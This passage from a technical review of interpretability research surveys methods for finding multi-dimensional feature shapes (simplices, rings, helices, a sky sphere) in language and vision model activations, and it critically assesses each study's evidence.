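Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. With K states, the triangle becomes a simplex with K corners. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers on such sequences and found this geometry in the activations, where each activation's position gives the probabilities of the hidden states. Engels and colleagues describe the pattern as a fractal and call it a clear example of a feature that must be multi-dimensional, although in a toy setting.

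A language model might similarly track the probabilities of different speakers or document types. With five possibilities, these probabilities would form a four-dimensional simplex, which persistent homology would miss.

### Thirteen candidates in Gemma 2 9B

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for such simplices in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, using a public SAE with 16,384 atoms. The search had four steps:

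1. Group the atoms by k-subspace clustering, so that the directions in each group lie close to one flat subspace. Levinson ran this once with 512 groups and once with 768, and kept groups that appeared to span at least three dimensions.
2. Rebuild the activations from each group's atoms, at every token where at least one of them is active.
3. Fit a simplex with AANet, a neural network that describes each point as a weighted average of K corners. The weights are the point's barycentric coordinates. They can't be negative and they sum to one, like probabilities.
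4. Repeat the fit for K from 2 to 7, and look for an elbow, a value beyond which more corners hardly reduce the error.

Levinson first tried the method on a small transformer whose training text mixed five independent sources. Each of the 432 tokens combined one symbol from every source. The method found a separate group of atoms for each source, and a linear readout from these groups explained 31% to 89% of the variance in the correct beliefs, 61% on average. These results come from the best of many settings, and one can identify that setting only by knowing the answer. Three of the sources had triangular beliefs, and for those the elbow fell correctly at three corners. The beliefs of the other two filled discs, so the trial did not test whether the method can recognise a simplex with four or more corners.

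In Gemma, 13 groups passed the geometric screening. Eleven had an elbow at three corners, which corresponds to an intrinsic dimension of two, and the other two had an elbow at four corners, which corresponds to three. None had a higher intrinsic dimension, although the fit allowed up to seven corners, or six dimensions. The span dimension could be higher than the intrinsic dimension, because AANet can bend the simplex.

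For comparison, Levinson divided the atoms at random into groups of the same sizes as the original ones. Only three of these random groups passed the screening, which suggests that the 13 candidates are not all due to chance. But those three contained 51, 47 and 17 atoms, while the candidates had between 4 and 26, so the two sets are not well matched.

### Does the mixture predict anything?

A group of atoms can produce a triangle even if the model never represents a mixture. Three unrelated atoms could each mark one kind of text, and AANet would place a corner at each. Levinson reasoned that in a real mixture, the coordinates together should predict the model's output better than any single atom. To test this, Levinson took the 50 next tokens whose predicted probabilities varied most and predicted each token's log-probability from the barycentric coordinates and, separately, from the best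 single atom. The comparison covered samples near the corners and in the interior of the simplex.

The table gives the share of the 50 tokens that the coordinates predicted better, along with the score from a steering test described below. Levinson used language models to suggest what the corners mean.

| Suggested corners | Atoms | Near corners | Interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
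| Content words, function words, specialised terms | 26 | 100% | 100% | – |
| Simple, formal and complex syntax | 22 | 100% | 58% | – |
| Function words, nouns, predicates | 22 | 0% | 100% | – |
| Simple, formal and instructional text | 10 | 0% | 84% | – |
| Third, first and second person | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.42 |
| Eight other candidates | 4–26 | 0–20% | 0–16% | 0.12–0.36 (seven groups) |
| Three null groups | 17–51 | 0–22% | 0% | 0.15–0.36 |

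Of the 13 candidates, three passed near the corners and four in the interior. Two passed in both places, so five passed in at least one. One caption in the paper is probably wrong to list a null group as passing on interior samples. In the rows beneath it, the coordinates lose on all 50 tokens in every null group, and the abstract and conclusion match the rows.

Levinson treats the contrast between five passes and none as the central result, but with only three null groups, it is weak evidence. If five of the 16 groups passed at random, there would be a 29% chance that all three null groups failed. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵, measure how consistently the 50 tokens favour the coordinates within one group, not whether real groups pass more often than null groups. They also assume that the tokens are independent, although all 50 predictions come from the same text samples.

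The test also favours the coordinates, because it compares a triangle's two free coordinates with one atom at a time. Three unrelated atoms that each mark one kind of text could therefore pass, since the coordinates would identify all three kinds while any one atom would identify only its own. A comparison with the best pair of atoms would be fairer. But Levinson chose the best atom separately for each token, which favours the atoms. A group of 51 offers more choices than a group of six, so it is harder for the large null groups to pass.

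### Steering towards a corner

Levinson also added a vector pointing towards a different corner of the simplex to Gemma's activations, and let the model continue the text. Another language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, judged whether the continuation matched the description of the new corner. The score is the average accuracy for the best combination of vector strength and duration.

The group for grammatical person scored highest, at 0.42. The other candidates did no better than the null groups, the best of which scored 0.36. Of the five groups that passed the prediction test, only the grammatical-person group was tested for steering, because Qwen could not reliably recognise the descriptions of the other four groups' corners in ordinary text. It was therefore the only group that could show both an advantage in prediction and a convincing steering score, the combination Levinson emphasises. If the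 steering scores were pure noise, it would still have a one in eight chance of scoring highest among the eight steered candidates.

The details of this group also make a mixture less likely. Near each corner, a single atom accounts for at least 97% of the group's activity. Automatic descriptions link these three atoms to programming, charities and conversational phrases, which do not obviously correspond to grammatical person. In the interior, where a mixture should matter most, the coordinates had no predictive power (average R² of −0.003, compared with 0.093 for the best atom). These results fit three separate features at least as well as they fit a belief spread over three possibilities.

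The second-person corner is doubtful. Of the 10,536 samples near corners, 8,258 were near this one, but Qwen classified only 7% of the samples it evaluated as matching the corner's description. Levinson calls it a phantom vertex and thinks it may represent a default state. The successful steering was between the third and first person, with accuracies of 0.67 in one direction and 0.43 in the other. A one-dimensional feature could also produce this movement along a line between two corners.

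The group with 26 atoms has the best predictive results, since its coordinates outperformed the comparison on every token, both near the corners and in the interior. Levinson suggests that the coordinates may track a real variable that is hard to name from short pieces of text, or that the group may combine several overlapping distinctions that predict well together without forming a single belief. Deciding between these explanations would require natural text with a known hidden state for each token, and Levinson found no such dataset for properties like grammatical person or register.

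## Methods that fit subspaces and regions directly to activations

The searches above learned single atoms, then had to guess which ones belonged together. Several newer methods avoid this guess by learning multi-dimensional units from the start: blocks of directions, regions of activation space, or quadratic functions of the activation. But training doesn't identify the shape of the data within a block. A four-dimensional block, for example, gives four axes and a cloud of points that might be a torus, a simplex, a twisted curve or a shapeless blob.

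### Choosing the width of a block

After their block-sparse featurizers did well on planted shapes, Fel and colleagues trained 288 of them on activations from DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. DINOv3 divides each image into patches, and its last layer produces a 768-entry activation for each patch. The featurizers had 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, 8 to 64 active blocks per patch, and 1 to 32 dimensions per block. A featurizer with one dimension per block is an SAE that allows negative weights.

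Since wider blocks always reconstruct better, Fel and colleagues compared widths by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy. To choose this accuracy, they rounded the activations more and more coarsely and passed them to linear classifiers trained on the unrounded ones. Performance on image classification and segmentation hardly dropped until the rounding error reached about 20% of the variance, while depth estimation got worse beyond about 10%.

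For G blocks, of which k are active, the description length is

log₂(G choose k) + bits for the weights + bits for the residual + (bits for the dictionary)/N

where N is the number of activations that share the dictionary. The first term is the cost of naming the active blocks. With 8,192 blocks of four dimensions and 16 active, it comes to 164 bits. An SAE with the same 32,768 directions and 64 active would need 664 bits, because it has to name each direction separately. Each weight costs about half the base-2 logarithm of its variance divided by the allowed error, so a ratio of 16 costs two bits. Wider blocks leave a smaller residual but have more weights to send.

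At the 20% error level, the Grassmannian version had its shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions, and the best width fell as the number of blocks grew. The vanilla version did best with blocks of one to three dimensions. Where the best width was one, single directions gave the shortest descriptions, which seems to conflict with the paper's claim that all three versions beat SAEs. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow, and they trust the direction of the effect more than any particular width.

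The comparison also favours blocks. Each curve holds G and k fixed while the blocks get wider, so identifying the active blocks always takes the same number of bits, and any reduction in the total comes from the smaller residual. The SAE at the start of a curve has only a quarter as many active coordinates as the model with blocks of four, and an SAE with equally many would be a stronger baseline.

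### What "two to four dimensions" measures

Fel and colleagues next measured how many of its dimensions a block uses. Their main measure, the stable rank, is a block's total variance divided by the variance along its strongest direction. The average stable rank levelled off near three, even for blocks with 16 dimensions, and they concluded that DINOv3's concepts typically have two to four dimensions.

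They call this intrinsic dimensionality, but the stable rank, like other variance-based measures, is closer to a span dimension, and it gives little weight to weaker directions. Measured instead by effective rank, which is based on the entropy of the variances, the vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used 60% to 66% of their 16 dimensions, or about ten. Both results can hold if one direction has a third of the variance and the rest is spread thinly over the other 15. The typical concept might therefore have three dimensions or ten, depending on how much the weaker directions count.

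### The curve behind the curve detectors

In 2020 Nick Cammarata and colleagues described curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations. SAE atoms later covered most of the orientations that the neurons missed, but each atom also covered only a narrow range. Fel and colleagues trained a featurizer with 16-dimensional blocks on the same network and found a single block that was active at every orientation.

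They then showed the network synthetic curves in 1,800 orientations θ and split the block's output into harmonics, the parts that vary as cos ωθ and sin ωθ. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Each harmonic lies in its own plane, where the output circles ω times as the synthetic curve rotates once. Capturing 89% of the shape's variance therefore takes six dimensions, although a single angle determines every position on it. The shape resembles the closed curve with b = 2a, but has a third ring at 3a and unequal radii. Its stable rank would be between two and four, so the DINOv3 average could easily include shapes like this one.

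To check that the higher harmonics were not noise, the researchers kept only the first harmonic of the block's input and replaced the rest with random noise of equal strength. The second and third harmonics of the output then each held 0.04% of the variance. This rules out noise, but it doesn't show that the network has a separate use for each harmonic. A ring of neurons that each respond only to a narrow range of orientations would produce a similar pattern, because such narrow responses contain higher harmonics.

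### Light, shadow and pretzels

To test DINOv3's three-dimensional blocks against a known physical cause, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models while moving the sun around and above them. They ranked the blocks by how closely their output followed the lighting. One block tracked the amount of sunlight reaching the object and another tracked the amount of cast shadow, and both were active for all twelve models. The length of the first block's output followed the renderer's own brightness values at every height of the sun. Because length is a single number, this confirms what the block responds to but reveals little about its shape.

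Blocks also worked better than single SAE directions for recognising image classes. The test gave the blocks an advantage, because the researchers trained a classifier to choose the best direction within each block, whereas an SAE atom has only one direction.

The steering experiments used SDXL, a text-to-image model. Fel and colleagues prompted it for a pretzel and held the pretzel block at a chosen point for four generation steps. Different points produced different pretzels. For hats, men and coffee, they fitted a Kohonen map, a two-dimensional grid that stretches to follow a cloud of points, and generated an image for each grid position. Neighbouring positions gave similar images, though the grid's axes had no clear meaning. The images are good evidence that positions inside a block affect what SDXL generates, but they don't show that the block's points form a surface, because a Kohonen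 map imposes a two-dimensional grid on any cloud of points.

### Blocks in language models

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity suits language less well than images. Dalili and Mahdavi applied it to language with SASA, their subspace-aware autoencoder. They trained it on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, using 4,096 six-dimensional blocks and 300 million tokens of web text. They also trained it on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, using eight-dimensional blocks and 500 million tokens.

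The GPT-2 experiments compared SASA with three SAE designs that had the same number of directions and used 120 weights per token. One of the main measures was absorption, which is how much of a feature is missing from its main units because more specific ones activate instead. For example, a more specific atom may activate in place of the "starts with S" atom on some words that start with S.

| Measure | SASA | Best of three SAEs |
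|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Absorption, concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Predicting activity from a verbal description | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The concept families are sets such as weekdays, colours and countries. Their absorption score counts a whole SASA block as one unit but each SAE atom separately, so it favours SASA. The first-letter score avoids this bias by using individual coordinates for both methods, but its result depends on the settings. With 60 weights per token, one SAE design scored 9.1% and SASA scored 10.7%, where lower is better. Identifying the family member, such as which weekday a text mentions, is a fairer test of internal structure because both methods could use at most six directions. Raising the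 limit to 24 narrowed the gap to 94.8% against 86.7%.

Dalili and Mahdavi also ran PCA on raw GPT-2 activations for two sets of prompts. They needed 14 components to explain 90% of the variance for prompts with time words and 33 for prompts with place names. These counts measure the dimension of the space spanned by a whole prompt set, not by a single feature, since the time prompts mix days, months, years and seasons in varied sentences. In a separate sample, where an SAE had first isolated the temporal part of each activation, 10 components were enough.

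A block can mix concepts just as much. One GPT-2 block responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own part of the block's six-dimensional space. This block is closer to a topic than to a feature, and the number of dimensions it uses would be a poor guide to the shape of any one of its concepts. Another block, in Mistral 7B, preserves the months as a complete ring in calendar order.

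Interventions showed that Mistral relies on some of these subspaces. In prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on", removing the part of the first weekday's activation that lies inside the weekday block lowered the total probability of weekday names from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. In prompts where an ordinary noun replaced the weekday, adding twice the block's average weekday vector raised that probability from 5.0% to 80.1%. Months gave similar results. But both interventions test only whether the model names any weekday. Testing the block's shape would require moving the activation from one weekday to another inside the block and checking which weekday the model then names.

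### Regions with their own directions

The mixture of factor analysers that Shafran and colleagues fitted picks one region c for each activation, with probability π_c, and places the activation inside it:

x = μ_c + W_c z + ε, with z ~ N(0, I) and ε ~ N(0, Ψ)

Here μ_c is the region's centre, the columns of W_c are its local directions, and z gives the position along them. The noise ε is independent in each coordinate. The density of all activations is then

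p(x) = Σ π_c N(x | μ_c, W_cW_cᵀ + Ψ), summed over the regions c

Training adjusts the centres, directions, noise and probabilities to make the observed activations as likely as possible. The researchers trained twelve mixtures on activations from two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, using 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions per mixture. They initialised each mixture with k-means centres and fitted it to 100 million activations.

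Some regions hold a single word in different contexts. In the region for "National", for example, directions separate sports leagues from government bodies. Other regions cover a theme, such as film genres, with one direction for fantasy, one for television and one for spy stories. In a sample of 670 regions, a language model judged that 61% had the same theme as at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% had the same theme as all three. To tell whether these figures are high, one would need the rate for randomly chosen regions.

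Shafran and colleagues used a localisation benchmark to test whether regions and directions carry information that the models use. A program learns from labelled examples which parts of a decomposition carry a variable, such as a city's continent. The score is how often changing only those parts changes the model's answer as intended. The last column shows DAS, a supervised method that learns its own directions for each variable.

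| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple-choice position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
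| Llama, multiple-choice position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture scored higher than the SAE in every row, though plain PCA did better than both on Llama's multiple-choice task. A further test on Gemma used only the regions' centres. The scores for continent, language and country barely changed, so for those variables it was enough to know which region an activation belonged to. On the multiple-choice task, where the variable is the position of the correct answer, the score fell from 80% to 39%. This is good evidence that the model uses some of the variation inside regions.

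The steering experiment used only the centres, so it doesn't test the multi-dimensional part of the fitted model. Shafran and colleagues moved an activation part of the way towards a centre, had the language model continue the words "I think that", and used another language model to score the result for relevance and fluency. The median score was about twice that of SAE features on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at Llama's layer 8. Prompting the language model about the concept did better still.

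### Quadratic features

A ring has a simple equation, x₁² + x₂² = 1, which uses squares of the coordinates. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, build such equations into the features. Each of their features multiplies two weighted sums of the activation:

fⱼ(x) = (lⱼ·x)(rⱼ·x)

Adding features together gives a general quadratic function, and the places where that function is constant can form spheres, ellipsoids or cones. The autoencoder reconstructs all products of pairs of entries in x, instead of x itself. For GPT-2 small that would be 589,824 products. Dooms and Gauderis avoid computing them by writing the squared error as

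fᵀKf − 2fᵀf + ‖x‖⁴, with Kᵢⱼ = (lᵢ·lⱼ)(rᵢ·rⱼ)

Another penalty encourages each feature to be active on only a few inputs. The penalty depends on the ratio between two measures of a feature's size, so the model can't reduce it by scaling down every value.

This design is appealing because the weights alone determine which subspace a group of features uses. Dooms and Gauderis show four such subspaces. The uses of the word "new" form a triangle, and the first digits of years form a circle. The other two subspaces, for verb negation and for conjunctions such as those that open a subordinate clause, look linear, even though the method was designed to find curved shapes.

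In four dimensions, quadratic features also cannot distinguish the torus from the closed curve with b = 2a. The reconstruction error depends on the data only through averages of products of four coordinates, and these averages are the same for both shapes, so the error is the same whatever the weights. The curve differs from the torus by satisfying x₁² − x₂² = x₃. Because x₃ is not squared, a feature could express this equation only if the activation had an extra coordinate with a constant value.

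SMixAE, the sparse mixture of autoencoders from the planted tests, was designed for language models. As Fel and colleagues describe it, SMixAE passes each activation through a nonlinear layer and divides the result among many small autoencoders, called experts. Each expert compresses its share to a few coordinates, and only the experts with the longest codes stay active. An expert's codes are points in a few dimensions, and the shape they form still has to be determined, as it does for a block.

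### From a block to a shape

In each of these methods, the researchers relied mainly on pictures or example texts to find out what a unit contains.

| Method | How the researchers read a unit |
|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers | Image patches coloured by the first three principal components, UMAP, generated images |
| SASA | Two- and three-dimensional PCA plots, example texts |
| Mixture of factor analysers | Example texts for each region and for both ends of each direction, three-dimensional plots |
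| Bilinear autoencoders | Projections coloured by activation strength |

Fel and colleagues colour image patches by assigning the first three components of a block to red, green and blue, which leaves no colour for a fourth. If a block held the torus and the missing coordinate were sin b, the points at b and −b would get the same colour. The harmonic analysis of the curve detectors went beyond three dimensions, but only because the researchers controlled the orientation of every test image.

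Using labels to choose the view can make points appear to fit a pattern by chance. For the GPT-2 block with time words, Dalili and Mahdavi fitted a projection that places the average points for the twelve months as close as possible to calendar positions on a circle. The fit combines six coordinates to place only twelve points, so it would explain about half the variance of the target positions even if the points were random. The result illustrates the months but is weak evidence that they form a ring. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that interpreting a block often relies on manual inspection and that a learned subspace does not come with meaningful coordinates.

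A mixture of factor analysers models every region as a Gaussian cloud, so a ring or a torus could appear only in the arrangement of neighbouring regions. Shafran and colleagues connect neighbouring centres in a graph and explore it to find related themes, but they don't use it to identify shapes.

The algorithms from earlier sections should work much better inside a block than on raw activations, because projecting onto the block removes most of the noise, as PCA would for the ring in 4,096 dimensions. Neither Fel and colleagues nor Dalili and Mahdavi report running persistent homology or an estimator such as TwoNN on their blocks.

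Anyone who tries this will need to account for how these methods choose active blocks. Only the blocks with the longest weight vectors stay active, so points near the centre of a block drop out of the data. If the block's true shape is a filled four-dimensional ball, the remaining points form a thick shell, and persistent homology would detect a three-dimensional hole that the selection rule created.

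## Shapes found by starting from a known concept

Researchers can also start from a concept whose values they know, such as the year a song came out. They collect activations for many values and look for a shape that follows those values. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unlabelled search by Bhalla and colleagues recovered only three of the nine shapes they had already mapped with labels. Other labelled studies help explain why unlabelled searches miss so many shapes.

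### The night sky as a sphere

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a map of the night sky in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They chose 188 objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They put each object's name into 25 unfinished sentences that don't mention coordinates, such as "in star atlases X lies close to", and recorded the activation at the last token.

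On a sphere of radius 1, an object's position is

(sin D, cos D sin R, cos D cos R)

where D is declination, the sky's equivalent of latitude, and R is right ascension, the equivalent of longitude. At each layer, the researchers used linear regression to predict these three coordinates from the top eight principal components. They tested the regression by leaving out one object at a time, fitting it to the other 187, and predicting where the missing object should be.

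In six of the seven models, the predictions explained up to 65–85% of the variance in position, and the median error fell to between 12 and 21 degrees, compared with about 90 degrees for predictions unrelated to the true positions. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the best predictions usually land in or near the right constellation.

The test is slightly less strict than it sounds, because leaving out Betelgeuse still leaves Rigel and Orion itself, which appear in similar texts and lie in the same part of the sky. But if a model had a separate cluster for each constellation, in no particular arrangement, eight components would explain only about 9% of the variance. The high scores therefore require the clusters to be arranged roughly as the constellations are in the sky.

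A flat chart with right ascension (R) and declination (D) as its axes would hold the same information as a sphere. The two differ mainly at the chart's edges. For example, the stars Alpheratz and Scheat are about 14 degrees apart in the sky but lie near opposite edges of the chart. Berdnikov and Liokumovich modelled the squared distance between two objects' activations as a weighted sum of the squared differences in their three spherical and two flat coordinates. Declination is too similar to sin D to tell the two apart, so the test depends on right ascension. The weight on right ascension was zero or negative in the top eight components, while the spherical coordinates had clearly positive weights.

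This result also determines whether the sky is one feature or two. On a flat chart of evenly scattered objects, R and D are independent, so the feature would be separable under Engels and colleagues' definition. On a sphere, the squares of the three coordinates sum to one in every orientation, so no rotation makes them independent.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich call the sphere the first known example of a "curved high-dimensional irreducible feature manifold". They use "high-dimensional" to mean having more dimensions than a curve. The surface has an intrinsic dimension of two and a span dimension of three, both below four, and can be shown in a three-dimensional plot. The span of three is partly an assumption, because a regression with three targets cannot find a fourth dimension even if the surface bends into one. The claim to be first is doubtful, because *There is a globe in your LLM* had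 already used probes to predict landmarks' three-dimensional coordinates on the globe.

Nobody has shown that the models use the sky sphere. When asked directly for coordinates, the models that can reason before answering placed most stars and other non-constellation objects within one degree of their true positions, far more accurately than the sphere does. One of these models was gpt-oss-120b, the only model in which the sphere hardly appeared.

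### Why a search of ordinary text could miss the sky

The sphere depends heavily on the prompts. Berdnikov and Liokumovich repeated the analysis with 25 sentences about other properties, such as "the temperature of X is" and "in mythology, X represents". The signal was almost zero in the top eight components and weak in the top 32, where it faded in later layers.

Position in the sky was one of the main things that varied across the original sentences, so it was among the top components. In many models, the strongest other direction was the one that separates stars from constellations. The researchers had started with a more varied set of sentences and kept the kind that gave better results, which asked about close neighbours and made clear that they meant the night sky.

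An unlabelled search does not select for such sentences. Suppose that a star's neighbours matter at one token in a million of ordinary text. The 300 million tokens that Dalili and Mahdavi used to train their method on GPT-2 would then include only 300 such points, spread over all the objects in the sky. The formula Fel and colleagues derived also penalises activating rare features more heavily, so a learned dictionary might never contain a separate block for the sky. Finding nothing in a search of ordinary text is therefore weak evidence against shapes that appear only in response to a particular question.

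### Learning the features of a concept

The sky regression tested for a sphere because the researchers expected one. The Manifold Probe, which Modell introduced, needs labels but no expected shape. An ordinary linear probe predicts the label z itself, such as a year. The Manifold Probe also learns which functions of z a weighted sum of the activation x can predict:

1. Find a function f, weights w and a constant b that minimise the average of (f(z) − w·x − b)². The function must have mean zero and variance one, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect answer. Penalties keep f smooth and the weights small.
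2. Repeat with the condition that each new function is uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and stop when the predictions on held-out data are no better than the mean.
3. Regress the activation on each function fₖ to find the direction uₖ that carries it. The estimated shape is φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … .

Modell searches for functions first and then for directions. The number of functions found estimates the span dimension. With the angle a as the label, a flat ring should give two functions, cos a and sin a, and the closed curve with b = 2a should give four.

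Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B using data that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had collected on 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and on 17,381 places in the United States. He used half of each set for training. For layer 16, he took the top five functions for time and the top 32 for place, and rotated each group so that each function would be near zero for most inputs. The rotated time functions roughly separate the decades, and each had an R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on held-out works. Many of the rotated place functions pick out a single state.

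If all 32 place functions are real, a concept with an intrinsic dimension of two spans at least 32 dimensions. But three were much more predictable than the rest. The probe also assumes that the label is independent of everything else in the activation, which is unlikely here. For example, Spanish place names are more common in the Southwest, so some functions that seem to represent location may partly represent language.

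To test whether Llama uses the time curve, Modell sampled 1,400 works and asked the model for their release years. He took the curve's point for a target year, multiplied it by 100, and added it to the activation at the last token of each title. The predicted years moved towards the target, most strongly at layers 8 and 14, and the effect was gone by layer 20. The model still answered with a year about as often as before, except for targets in the 1950s.

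Modell claims only "some success". By the probe's definitions, the added vector was 100 times as large as the year's estimated contribution to the activation, so the test doesn't show what the model does with a contribution of normal size. The steering also used curves fitted in only three dimensions. The result is good evidence that those dimensions can affect the answer, but the experiment didn't test the other time functions.

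The number of labelled activations used to train the probe should be large compared with the number of dimensions. Modell suggests tens of thousands for the largest models, or reducing the dimensions with PCA first if there are fewer. Many concepts, such as the seven weekdays or the 88 constellations, don't have tens of thousands of distinct values.

### One number on several rings

Arithmetic offers a curve that spans more dimensions than a plot can show. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, recorded GPT-J's activations for the whole numbers from 0 to 360. They then took a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the activations repeat with each period as the number rises. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. For numbers from 0 to 99, the first principal component also rose roughly in a straight line. They therefore modelled the activation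 for a number a as a weighted combination of nine functions:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The paper calls this shape a generalised helix. The period of 100 was chosen partly by judgement, because we use base ten. One number determines each point, so the intrinsic dimension is one. For whole numbers, the sine with period 2 is always zero, so the span dimension is at most eight. With θ = 2πa/10, the rings for periods 10 and 5 have angles θ and 2θ, and together they form the closed curve with b = 2a.

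When each number has a position on two rings of radius 1, with periods 10 and 100, the number 37 is about 0.62 away from each of 27, 36, 38 and 47. The hundred numbers therefore form a rough 10 × 10 grid of tens and units. A program given only the distances would probably report a surface instead of a curve, as with the 59 numbers of modular addition.

To test whether models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J prompts with the wrong first number. They replaced the activation on that number with the helix's approximation of the activation for the correct number, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose. The table compares the helix with the whole activation, its first nine principal components, and a polynomial with nine terms. Each entry is for the best layer.

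| Task | Whole activation | Nine components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered most of the effect of the whole activation. A helix fitted with the numbers in random order had no comparable effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit the numbers in just any order. But the nine components did better on three tasks, which suggests that the activations contain structure the formula doesn't capture.

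### Brackets, tables and powers of ten

Labels don't always lead to a clean curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied several ordered quantities in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. They averaged the activations for each value, ran PCA on the averages, and counted the components needed to explain 90% of the variance.

| Quantity | Number of values | Components needed |
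|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 11 | 1 |
| Column in a table | 9 | 1 |
| Indentation in Python code | 6 | 2–3 |
| Row in a table | 15 | 1–4 |
| Order of magnitude of a number | 9 | 4–5 |

The averages in the last row showed no clear progression from small numbers to large ones, though the row might look like a curve that needs four or more dimensions. Nine averages span at most eight dimensions, so needing four or five of them is not very informative. A linear probe could still predict the order of magnitude, with a best R² between 0.54 and 0.69 on new data, so being able to read a quantity from the activations is weak evidence that it has an orderly shape.

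The finding that bracket depth needs only one component is also less convincing than it seems. In Gemma 2 2B, depth zero had its own direction, while depths two to ten had nearly identical averages. Two clusters, one for tokens inside brackets and one for tokens outside, would also need only one component. The probes for bracket depth were at least 99% accurate on their training data but only 53% to 57% on new data.

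Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean curves appear when the token reveals the value. That may be part of the explanation, but the choice of label and text also matters. Numbers form a helix when labeled by their exact value in addition problems, but show no clear order when labeled by their power of ten in web text.

### How researchers found the counting curve

When Gurnee and colleagues studied the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku (intrinsic dimension one, span dimension six), they could label every token because a program can count the characters. They still made little progress when they began with probes and interventions alone. They hadn't realised they needed to separate the current count from the line's total width, or that the model represents the width only at line breaks, and their first probes looked for a straight line.

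The first clue came from a dictionary of 10 million features, learned without labels by a method related to the SAE. In one test sentence, two features were active on the same word, one responding to counts of about 35 to 55 and the other to counts of about 45 to 65. The researchers averaged every feature's activity at each count and found ten features whose activity rose and fell smoothly along the line. Each covers part of the curve, and together they cover all of it. Activations rebuilt from these ten features alone stay close to the averages for all 150 counts.

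The dictionary alone did not reveal the curve. The researchers saw dozens of features related to line breaks, but the example texts did not make clear how the features differed. The researchers could tell them apart only after testing them on synthetic text with known line widths.

Once they had the curve, they could work out how the model uses it. An attention head, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, scores each earlier token by a dot product between two transformed activations. To notice that a line is nearly full, a head must compare the current count i with the line width k. If each quantity were a length along a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which only grows. Suppose instead that both lie on a ring, at angles iω and kω, and the head turns one ring by an angle δ. The dot product is then proportional to

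cos((k − i)ω − δ)

It peaks when the width exceeds the count by δ/ω, which is a signal that the line is about to end.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that align the full curve for character count with the curve for line width. Before a head's transformation, the cosine similarity between the directions for count and width is at most about 0.25. Afterwards, it is close to 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. A single head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so several heads use different offsets, and their summed outputs form a curve in two dimensions. Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't.

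Several heads also build the curve together. Each important head in the first layer contributes a nearly straight line, and the curve appears only when these lines are added together.

### What labels can and cannot supply

Labels help undo superposition. If n activations share the same value of a concept, averaging them preserves the concept's contribution and shrinks the random variation from other features by a factor of √n. With 1,000 activations per value, that variation falls to about a thirtieth. Labels also put the points in order, which the Fourier transform for the number helix required. For new inputs, they provide a correct answer to check against.

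With labels, researchers can also compare several possible shapes. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a method for this and found circles, lines and clusters for different time-related concepts. An earlier version, *Shape Happens*, reports that the shapes depend on the task and the prompt. A concept may therefore have several shapes, and a search under one kind of prompt would find only one.

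A label also limits what a search can find, because a shape that varies smoothly with its label can't have a higher intrinsic dimension than the label. Years, counts and numbers have one coordinate, and positions on a map or in the sky have two. Searches using these labels have found curves and surfaces that span well over four dimensions of activation space, but they could not have found a shape with an intrinsic dimension of four. Finding one would require a concept with four coordinates and inputs that vary all of them, and ten values of each coordinate would make 10,000 combinations.

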